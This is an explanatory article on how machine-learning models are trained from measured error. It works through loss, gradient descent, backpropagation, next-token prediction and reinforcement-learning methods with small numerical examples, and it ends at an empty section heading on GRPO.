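# Error as the training signal in machine learning: how models are corrected, and why some error remains

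## What counts as an error in machine learning

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An error is most often a number, the distance between a program's output and a target that its makers could measure. Training changes the program, usually in a very large number of small steps, to reduce this number. People also use the word for a wrong answer when they test the finished program, and for a failure that harms someone once the program is in use. Low error in one of these senses does not guarantee low error in the others.

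### A model, its parameters and its loss

Training changes a model, which is a function that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as the label "spam". Its formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure sets.

A spam filter small enough to check by hand shows the idea. For each message, let x₁ be the number of times the word "prize" occurs, and let x₂ be 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 if not. The filter computes a score

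$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1$$

and blocks the message if the score is above zero. The parameters are 2, −3 and −1. A stranger's message with one "prize" in it scores 1, so the filter blocks it. The same message from a friend scores −2 and goes through. Large language models have the same basic character with far more numbers: the biggest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion parameters.

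Supervised learning sets a model's parameters using examples for which someone has already supplied the right output. For instance, people sort old mail by hand and label each message "spam" or "legitimate". The label is the target. A loss function compares the model's output with the target and returns a number, by convention 0 for a perfect output and more for a worse one. The simplest loss function, as described in *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 if the output matches the label and 1 if it does not.

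The 0–1 loss is close to what people ordinarily mean by a mistake, but it is a poor guide for training, because most small changes to a parameter leave it exactly where it was. A smoother loss works better. For the toy filter, one can turn the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and take as the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. Four labelled messages then come out like this:

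| Message | Label | Score | Probability of spam | Log loss | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, "prize" once | spam | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Friend, "prize" once | legitimate | −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Friend on a book-prize jury, "prize" three times | legitimate | 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 1 |
| Stranger, no "prize" | legitimate | −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0 |

Three of the four verdicts are right, but none of the log losses is zero. A model that gives the correct verdict a probability of only 73% can still improve.

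The average loss over the training examples is the empirical risk. For a model f with parameters θ and n training pairs of input x and label y, it is

$$R_{emp}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here it is 0.72 with the log loss and 0.25 with the 0–1 loss. Changing the address-book parameter from −3 to −6 lets the juror's message through, and the two averages drop to 0.24 and 0. That change is training in miniature. (Usage is loose on this point. As *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) notes, people often write "loss function" when they mean the average over the training data.)

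### Error on cases the model has not seen

Nobody needs a filter for mail that somebody has already sorted. What matters is the expected loss on new messages, which statisticians call the risk:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

The average here covers every message that the source of the mail might produce, each weighted by its probability. "Risk" is the technical term for this average. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the ideal as choosing the parameters that minimise this risk. That isn't possible because the probabilities are unknown, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is an estimate of it.

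Training error can greatly underestimate the error on new data. With −6 in place, the toy filter makes no mistakes on its four training messages. But if a spammer takes over a friend's account and sends a message containing "prize" three times, the message scores −1 and gets through. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make the same point with a plot of measurements that lie almost on a straight line. A complicated curve can pass through every point, giving a training error of zero, while the straight line misses most of them slightly. If the straight line is the true relation, the curve will do worse on the next measurement. We cannot tell from the training data alone which is better.

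Developers therefore fit the parameters on a training set and measure the error on a test set kept out of training. The average loss on the test set is a fair estimate of the risk if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will later handle and nobody tuned the model on them. That condition often fails. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists label only a few compounds, which they pick by hand rather than at random. Even with perfect sampling, the risk may not reach zero, because some inputs do not determine their label. For example, a person who is 1.80 metres tall could be a man or a woman.

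### Learning from text and from reward

Labels are expensive, and a language model needs far more examples than people could label. Its developers get around this by taking the target from the text itself. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text x₀ … x_T the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1};\, \theta)$$

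which is the toy filter's log loss with a whole vocabulary of possible answers in place of two. (*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes it without the minus sign, as a sum to maximise.) Every sentence ever written becomes a supply of exercises with answers attached. The answer is whatever the writer put next, true or not.

Reinforcement learning does without an answer to copy. The model produces an attempt of its own, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward. In the version now common for mathematics and programming, it comes from a verifier: a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored one, say, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then maximises the expected reward

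$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(o, a)\big]$$

where o is the model's response to a question, a is the reference answer, and r is the verifier's score. A reward of zero marks an attempt as a failure and carries no information about what would have succeeded.

Checking only whether a final answer is right gives a model little information, but it can help where demonstrations fall short. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on a small budget, describes a model that had learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert examples. In those examples, the experts searched, judged the results too thin, and searched again. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate the experts' searches but not to judge when a second search was worthwhile, and Verma argues that no set of demonstrations could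 cover every case of that decision. A verifier can still check whether the final answer was right. This is one developer's experience, but the reasoning holds wherever checking an answer is easier than demonstrating how to reach it.

Developers of language models combine these methods in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across web pages, code and scientific papers, 15.1 trillion tokens of them for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Verma notes that, when asked for the capital of France, it may reply with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training data. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to demonstrations, which pair instructions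 with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers of which a judge preferred one, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents that the Allen Institute for AI took its reasoning model through those steps in that order. The K2-Horizon team ran reinforcement learning first on its largest model and finished with demonstrations. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and its post-training at 45 billion, less than one per cent as much. The gap in time is narrower. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training, during which they ran each stage several times with different settings.

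### Loss, wrong answers and harm

A spam filter illustrates the difference between training loss, a wrong answer on a test and a harmful failure in use.

Loss does not always match wrong answers. In the toy example, correct verdicts had losses above zero, and a filter with no training mistakes let spam through. Wrong labels also cause a mismatch. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that people who sort mail by hand sometimes mark a legitimate message as spam. A filter that classifies such a message correctly incurs a loss, and training pushes the filter towards the wrong verdict.

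An early study of a real spam filter shows how the number of wrong answers can differ from the harm they do. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues used 2,893 messages: 481 pieces of spam that one of them had received and 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter estimated the probability of spam from the words in a message. They divided the mail into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. The best version was right 97.1% of the time. This is less impressive given that having no filter would be right 83.4% of the time, since every legitimate message would arrive. The reported percentages imply that the filter let through about 83 pieces of spam and blocked about 2 legitimate messages.

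Whether that is good depends on what happens to blocked mail. In a companion paper, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues count blocking a legitimate message as being as bad as missing a piece of spam if the filter only flags suspected spam, 9 times as bad if it returns the message and asks the sender to post it again, and 999 times as bad if it deletes the message. If this factor is λ, blocking a message that is spam with probability p has an expected loss of λ(1 − p), and letting it through has an expected loss of p, so the filter should block only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The thresholds for the three cases are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999.

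If a filter deletes what it blocks, each legitimate message it blocks counts as much as 999 missed spam messages. For the filter that was right 97.1% of the time, the 2 blocked messages count for 1,998 and the missed spam for 83, a total of 2,081, against 481 for having no filter. By this measure it is more than four times as bad as having no filter, although its test answers are the same as before. Raising the threshold to 0.999 helped in one configuration, which blocked no legitimate mail and still caught 63% of the spam. But the advantage disappeared when Androutsopoulos and colleagues changed the number of words the filter looked at or gave it less training mail, because blocking a single legitimate message was enough to erase it. They concluded that a filter that deletes what it blocks was "not safe enough to use".

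A legitimate email lost to a spam filter can be expensive. In the Florida case *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), a law firm said it never saw an order on attorneys' fees that the court had emailed to both sides in March 2014. The firm learned of the order only after the deadline for an appeal had passed. It had set its mail server to delete suspected spam permanently and without notice, against the advice of its own computer consultant. The server kept no logs, so nobody could prove that the filter had deleted the order, and the opinion does not establish whether the filter was a learned model or a set of hand-written rules. The appeals court still refused relief, blaming the firm's set-up and noting that the opposing firm had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks. According to ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails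 is blamed for failure*, as much as $1 million was at stake. On a test set, misclassifying the order would be one error among thousands, and it would probably have been only a nuisance if the firm had flagged suspected spam and left it in the inbox.

A system can also fail in use without its model giving a wrong answer. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes, and some mail reached users unscanned, under a warning banner. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the failure to a temporary fault in another component, followed by automatic retries that overloaded the checking systems. Testing the classifier's accuracy would not have predicted this failure.

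This raises three questions. How does training use a single number, the measured error, to change billions of parameters in a useful direction, including when there is a reward but no answer to copy? What is the error measured against, if labels and writers can be wrong and a verifier can check the wrong thing? How much error is left when training ends, and can anything remove it?

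## How a measured error changes a model's parameters

A loss is a single number, and on its own it gives no hint of which parameters to change. Training gets this information from the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. Where a slope is positive, lowering the parameter lowers the loss. Where it is negative, raising the parameter does. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, each by an amount proportional to its slope:

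$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

L is the loss, θ is any one of the parameters, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses.

### One weight and one example

Take a model with one parameter, a weight w that multiplies the input x. The weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 1. The target t is 3, which leaves an error of 2. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(t − wx)², its slope with respect to w is −(t − wx)x, and gradient descent changes the weight by

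$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - wx)\,x$$

or learning rate times error times input. The input belongs in the formula because it determines how much the weight affected the output. If the input is zero, the weight had no effect, and it stays as it was.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first change is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. The weight becomes 0.9, the output 1.8 and the error 1.2. The second change is 0.24, which brings the error to 0.72. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηx², here 0.6, so the changes to the weight shrink along with the error. After ten steps the error is about 0.012, but repeated multiplication by 0.6 never makes it exactly zero.

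The learning rate decides whether this works at all:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Error at the start and after each of three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2, 1.2, 0.72, 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 2, −1.2, 0.72, −0.43 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2, −2, 2, −2 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 2, −2.8, 3.92, −5.49 |

At 0.6, every step goes in the right direction, but each one overshoots the target by more than the last. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes the rule by the fraction of the error that a step removes, which is 0.4 in the first row. The process is stable while that fraction stays between 0 and 2.

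Engineers know this as the delta rule or the Widrow-Hoff rule. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, used a version of it to train a machine called Adaline. An operator entered a pattern, such as a crude letter T, on a grid of 16 switches and read the error off a meter. The machine had 17 adjustable weights, one for each switch and one constant. The operator changed each weight by enough to remove a seventeenth of the error. After all 17 changes, the error on that pattern was zero, and the operator moved on to the next one. Widrow and Lehr recall that the procedure had existed for several months before anyone discovered that it followed the slope of the squared error.

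Adaline removed the whole error at every step, as in the second row of the table. After the operator corrected the weights for a second pattern, the error on the first was usually small but no longer zero, because both patterns shared the same weights. Suppose the one-weight model has a second example with input 1 and target 1. The first example needs a weight of 1.5 and the second needs a weight of 1, so correcting each in full, in turn, makes the weight alternate between the two values forever.

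The total loss on both examples is lowest at a weight of 1.4, where the errors are 0.2 and −0.4. Multiplying each error by its input gives 0.4 and −0.4, which cancel. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent on the total loss stops changing the weight even though the model fits neither example exactly.

### The error signal for a classifier

A model that chooses between classes needs a different loss. It first computes a score for each class, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

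$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Exponentiation makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. In an example from a University of Washington lecture (Krishna and Pratt, 2026), a classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 3.2 for "cat" and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier is wrong and fairly confident.

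The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class c is the negative logarithm of that class's probability. This is the spam filter's log loss extended to any number of classes. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$L = -\log p_c = -s_c + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

The slope of the second term with respect to score j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum, which is just p_j. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So

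$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where the target y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The slope is the predicted probability minus the target. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the slopes are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Gradient descent raises the second score and lowers the other two, the first much more than the third. Applied directly to the scores with a learning rate of 1, one such step would raise the second class's probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

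Training changes the weights that produce the scores. The slope for a weight is (p_j − y_j) times the input that the weight multiplies. This has the same form as the delta rule but the opposite sign, because the delta rule subtracts the output from the target.

This is enough to train the four-message spam filter properly. Its weights were 2 for "prize" and −3 for a sender in the address book, with a constant of −1, and it wrongly blocked a message from a friend on a book-prize jury. Counting spam as 1 and legitimate mail as 0, the predicted probability minus the target is −0.27, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.27 for the four messages. Multiplying each difference by the message's inputs and averaging over the messages gives slopes of 0.62 for the "prize" weight and 0.25 for each of the other two parameters. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to 1.38 and −3.25 and the constant to −1.25.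 The average loss falls from 0.72 to 0.36, and the filter now classifies all four messages correctly.

Gradient descent mostly lowers the "prize" weight, because the word occurs three times in the message with the largest error. A person would probably fix the juror's message by trusting the address book more. The gradient step also lowers the spam probability of the stranger's message from 0.73 to 0.53, so the filter only just blocks that spam.

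Cross-entropy suits this job better than squared error, which would only weakly correct some of the worst mistakes. If the loss were half the squared difference between p and y, the slope with respect to the score would be (p − y)p(1 − p). For a legitimate message that the filter calls spam with 99% confidence, that slope is about 0.01, while the cross-entropy slope is 0.99.

### Passing the error back through layers

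A single layer of weights can only add up evidence from its inputs, which isn't enough for some tasks. One example is detecting whether a row of six on-off values is the same read forwards and backwards, where no single value is evidence either way. A network can solve this with hidden units, which compute intermediate values from the inputs and feed them to the output. Hidden units are difficult to train because the examples supply a target only for the output, so there is no obvious error for the hidden units to put into the delta rule.

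Backpropagation solves this by working out how much the final loss would change if each hidden value changed. A small network is enough to follow it through. There is one input x and there are two hidden units, which compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a_1 x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a_2 x)$$

and the output is y = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂. The weights into the hidden units are a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1, and the weights out of them are b₁ = 2 and b₂ = −0.5. As before, the input is 2, the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error.

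In the forward pass, the hidden values are 1 and 2, so the output is y = 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The loss is 2, and its slope with respect to the output is y − t = −2.

The backward pass starts from the output's slope of −2. An output weight's slope is the output's slope times the hidden value that the weight multiplies, so it is −2 × 1 = −2 for b₁ and −2 × 2 = −4 for b₂. A hidden value's slope is the output's slope times the weight connecting that value to the output, so it is −2 × 2 = −4 for h₁ and −2 × −0.5 = 1 for h₂. The output is too low, so h₁ should rise, but h₂ should fall because its output weight is negative. These two slopes serve as the missing hidden errors, and multiplying them by the input gives slopes of −8 for a₁ and 2 for a₂.

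This is the chain rule of calculus, which for a₁ reads

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial a_1} = (-2)(2)(2) = -8$$

Only when all four slopes are ready does the update change the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01:

| Weight | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | −8 | 0.58 |
| a₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
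| b₁ | 2 | −2 | 2.02 |
| b₂ | −0.5 | −4 | −0.46 |

The output rises from 1 to 1.44 and the loss falls from 2 to 1.21. A learning rate of 0.1 worked well for the single weight, but here it would raise the output to 5.56 and leave a bigger error than at the start, because four weights would be adjusted at once for the same error.

In a network with more layers, the backward pass repeats the same calculation one layer at a time. If a hidden value feeds several units in the next layer, its slope is the sum of their contributions.

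The max(0, ·) in the hidden units has no effect here because both sums are positive. If one were negative, the unit would output 0 and have a slope of 0, and the weight into it would not change on that example. Without some bend like this in the function, the second layer would add nothing, because layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer (Stanford University lecture slides, 2026). Here they would reduce to one weight of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same model as in the first example.

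### Who discovered it, and why it is affordable

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the method famous, partly by showing what hidden units could learn. One of their networks learned to detect whether its input was symmetric, using two hidden units and 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs. Another learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, from facts such as who was whose aunt. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input that did not indicate nationality or generation, but some hidden units came to represent these features. Four test cases are very few, but the hidden units showed that an error measured only at the output could produce useful intermediate features.

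Others had found the method earlier. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) traces the underlying calculation through several fields. One of its inventors was Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, who thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors. Widrow and Lehr credit Paul Werbos with developing it for neural networks in 1971 and publishing it in a 1974 dissertation that remained almost unknown. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants.

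Backpropagation looks simple in hindsight, but neural network researchers missed it throughout the 1960s. Widrow and Lehr explain that these researchers worked almost entirely with units that switched abruptly between two outputs. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the unit passes no error signal back.

Backpropagation matters so much in practice because it gets every slope from one forward and one backward pass. Estimating the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and running the model again would take about 379 billion extra runs for a single step of the largest K2-Horizon model. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Griewank's own analysis gives a factor of three for the gradient when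 counting only multiplications. In either case the factor does not grow with the number of parameters. Backpropagation does need extra memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass, such as h₁, which the slope for b₁ depended on in the small network.

Training with gradients does not guarantee the best possible parameters. A gradient describes only how the error changes near the current parameters, so training can stop where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely found this to be a serious problem, except in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

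### Small batches and fading signals

Rumelhart and colleagues added up the slopes over all their training examples before each change to the weights. This is feasible with 100 facts about two families, but each step would take far too long with trillions of tokens of text.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random sample, called a batch, and immediately takes a step. Calvin University's *Neural Models*, a set of course slides, lists the cycle: get some data, run the forward pass, compute the loss, run the backward pass and update the parameters. Then the cycle repeats with another batch.

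The smallest possible batch is a single example, which the delta rule already uses. Widrow and Lehr call the resulting gradient crude but show that it is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. The two conflicting examples from earlier show both properties. At the best compromise weight of 1.4, the true gradient is zero, but the first example alone gives a step up and the second an equal step down, so training on one at a time keeps moving the weight away from its best value. If training alternates between them with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends up moving back and forth between about 1.39 and 1.43. At 0.01 it stays between 1.399 and 1.403 but takes much longer to get there. Widrow and Hoff had already noticed in 1960 that faster adaptation made the adjustments noisier and poorer.

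Larger batches also reduce the noise, because the differences between individual examples partly cancel out. If the examples are chosen randomly, the noise typically falls in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times as large takes 100 times as much computation but is only 10 times less noisy. Training therefore often works better with many rough steps than with a few precise ones.

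Examples in a batch that the model already gets right each contribute little to the update. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus 1, so it is −0.8 at a probability of 0.2, −0.1 at 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.99. Backpropagation uses these output slopes as factors in calculating the slopes for earlier layers, so a small slope at the output usually means a small change throughout the network. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 990 examples in a batch of 1,000 and 0.2 on the other 10, those 10 examples supply about 45% of the total signal, measured at the scores of the correct classes.

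This concentrates training on what the model has not yet learned, which is usually what a developer wants, but also on mislabelled examples. When a good model correctly gives a message a 1% probability of being spam but the label is "spam", the slope is −0.99, which is nearly as large in magnitude as it can be.

The error signal shrinks but never reaches zero, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. Training can therefore keep increasing the scores of examples that the model has long classified correctly. Rumelhart and colleagues prevented this in the family-tree network by treating the error as zero once an output that should be on exceeded 0.8, or one that should be off fell below 0.2. The perceptron rule, an older method that Widrow and Lehr compare with the delta rule, goes further and makes no change when the classification is correct. It therefore stops if it finds weights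 that classify every example correctly. If no such weights exist, it keeps making changes forever and often fails to reach a low error.

### The next word as the target

A language model is a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The text continues with "all", so the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82, and the slopes for the four scores are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Backpropagation carries these slopes back through every layer. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and each token's score gets a slope in the same way.

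The signal is still strong even though "all" was already the model's first choice. "The" would not have been a mistake in the ordinary sense, since many good sentences continue that way, but the loss compares the prediction only with the word this writer used.

After the prediction for "all", training moves on to the next word and gives the model the real text so far, even if the model would have chosen different words. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. It keeps one wrong prediction from affecting later ones. It also means that the model always trains on text that people wrote, while in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes in them. The loss for a batch is the average of the losses at all its positions.

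This calculation does not depend on whether the text is true. Jurafsky and Martin give "The square root of 4 is 2" as an example of a sentence a model could learn some mathematics from. Suppose that the first six words occur 20 times in the training text, followed 19 times by "2" and once, through a misprint, by "3", and that nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes the misprint. Suppose also that a model gives "2" a probability of 0.95 and "3" a probability of 0.05. Each accurate sentence then gives the score for "2" a slope of −0.05, and the misprint gives it a slope of 0.95. These slopes sum to zero (19 × −0.05 + 0.95 = 0), so there is nothing left to correct. Giving "3" a lower probability would bring the model closer to the truth but raise its loss on this text.

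The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text for each context. If the misprints mostly occur on carelessly written pages, a model that can recognise such pages can lower its loss by giving "3" a higher probability there. The same applies to writing habits that are not factual errors. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model that repeatedly sees sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

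Developers can influence the targets by choosing the text. Jurafsky and Martin describe filters that score web pages for quality, often by favouring material similar to Wikipedia or books. This probably removes some falsehoods, but a well-written false sentence can pass such a filter, and its words then become targets. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both compare the model's prediction with a particular word, which a reward does not supply.

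## How reinforcement learning works without a correct answer to copy

A label gives the correct output regardless of what the model produced, while a reward only scores the model's output. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, calls labels instructive feedback and rewards evaluative feedback.

The classifier described earlier gave three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when the second was correct. Training on the label raises the second class's score immediately. In reinforcement learning, the model could instead pick an answer at random with those probabilities and get a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Four times out of five it gets 0, which doesn't show which of the other two answers would have been better.

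### Trying things out

The learner therefore has to try actions whose value it doesn't know. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each offering ten actions that give noisy rewards around different averages. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, eventually averaged a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries at that action gave low rewards and it never went back. A learner that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, but its random choices kept it from taking the best action more than 91% of the time.

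A language model explores by sampling each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Its answers then become its training data, so the data change as the model does. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two ways of fine-tuning a small model on its own correct answers. One collected all the answers from the starting model, and the other kept sampling from the model as it improved. The results were similar early in training, but the second method did clearly better later. A model that learns from its own attempts has no good answer to learn from if it never produces one.

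### From a reward to a gradient

Backpropagation requires calculating how the loss changes when the output changes slightly. This usually can't be calculated for a reward, because the reward comes from a game, a person or a test program outside the model. Policy gradient methods instead calculate how the probability of each answer changes when the model's parameters change.

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action or answer a a probability π(a). If answer a earns reward r(a), the expected reward is

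$$J = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the slope with respect to a parameter θ is the sum of r(a) ∂π(a)/∂θ over all answers. Nobody can list every possible answer to a question, but the slope of a logarithm helps here. Since ∂log π/∂θ equals ∂π/∂θ divided by π,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(a)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

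This is an average over answers drawn from the model itself, so a single sampled answer gives an unbiased estimate of it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of learning rules on this result and named it REINFORCE:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here b is a number called the baseline, which can be zero for now.

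The last factor is the step that supervised learning would take if the sampled answer were the label, and REINFORCE scales that step by the reward. In the three-answer example with a learning rate of 1, drawing the second answer changes the scores by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, the same as a label would. Drawing either of the others changes nothing. The model draws the second answer one time in five, so the average change is −0.14, +0.16 and −0.02, a fifth of what a label would give.

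If the one right answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the average training signal is the signal from a labeled answer multiplied by the model's chance of producing that answer. If this chance is one in a thousand, the average signal is a thousand times weaker than the label's. This is a good reason to start with pretraining and demonstrations, which make good answers likely enough for a reward to reinforce.

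### Why methods subtract a baseline

Suppose that each of the three rewards is 4 higher, so that the answers earn 4, 5 and 4. The second answer is still better by the same margin. But with no baseline, REINFORCE now raises the score of whichever answer the model happens to draw, and that usually lowers the score of the best one:

| Answer drawn | Probability | Reward | Change to second score, no baseline | Change to second score, baseline of 4.2 |
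|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 4 | −0.8 | +0.04 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | +4.0 | +0.64 |
| Third | 0.1 | 4 | −0.8 | +0.04 |
| Average | | 4.2 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The average change is the same in both columns, but without the baseline, eight steps in ten go the wrong way. Subtracting the baseline, the average reward of 4.2, removes most of this noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an answer scored than expected.

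The baseline doesn't alter the average because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, b\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta} = b\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \sum_a \pi(a) = 0$$

This works for any baseline that does not depend on the answer drawn. In Sutton and Barto's tests on ten-action problems whose average rewards were near 4, learning was much worse without a baseline. They recommend the average reward as a simple baseline that works well, though it may not be the best.

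Training can end in the wrong place even if the average step is in the right direction. Williams points out that one simple two-action version of REINFORCE always settles on one action, and that there is always some chance it settles on the worse one. A run of bad luck can make the better action so unlikely that the learner stops trying it, and then it never receives the rewards that could correct the mistake.

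### When the reward comes late

In a game of chess, the result arrives many moves after the decisions that caused it. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, argues for learning from the changes between successive predictions rather than waiting for the end to adjust them all. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives 75%. The forecaster can raise the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used the same idea in 1959.

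The quantity to predict is the value V of a situation, or state, which is the total reward that the learner can expect from there on. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. After a step from state s to state s′ that earns reward r, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

or reward plus discounted next value minus current value. If the current value is 0.5, the reward 0, the discount 0.9 and the next value 0.8, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the current value rises to 0.522.

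This is the delta rule again, with 0.72 as the target, but the target is itself an estimate. Sutton and Barto describe the method as learning "a guess from a guess". If the next state is really worth only 0.3, the target should have been 0.27 and the update should have lowered the value.

The method can still work because real rewards keep entering the calculation. The value of the last state before the end depends only on an actual reward, so its estimate becomes accurate first, and the estimates for earlier states can then be corrected toward a better target. Sutton and Barto report proofs that the estimates converge to the true values for a fixed policy, if the learner keeps a separate value for each state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. In a test on random walks along five positions, temporal-difference learning was consistently more accurate than updating only after each walk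 ended. After 100 walks with a constant learning rate of 0.1, however, the estimates were about as close to the true values as they would ever get, and they kept fluctuating.

Estimated targets can also introduce errors. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, estimates a value for each action and uses the highest estimate in the next state as part of its target. Sutton and Barto tested it on a choice between going right, which ends the game with a reward of 0, and going left, which leads to many further actions with random rewards averaging −0.1. Going right is therefore better, but some of the actions on the left look good by luck, and taking the highest estimate selects the luckiest. At first, Q-learning went left much more often than right, and even in the long run it went left about 5% more often than it should have. Keeping two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action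 and the other to value it, almost eliminated the problem.

Actor-critic methods combine value estimates with the policy gradient. The critic learns the values, and the actor is the policy, which uses the temporal-difference error as its advantage. In the example above, the action earned no reward but gets an advantage of 0.22 because it led to a better position. The actor can learn at every step and with less noise, but any error in the critic's values also affects the policy.

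### GRPO, the group method for language models

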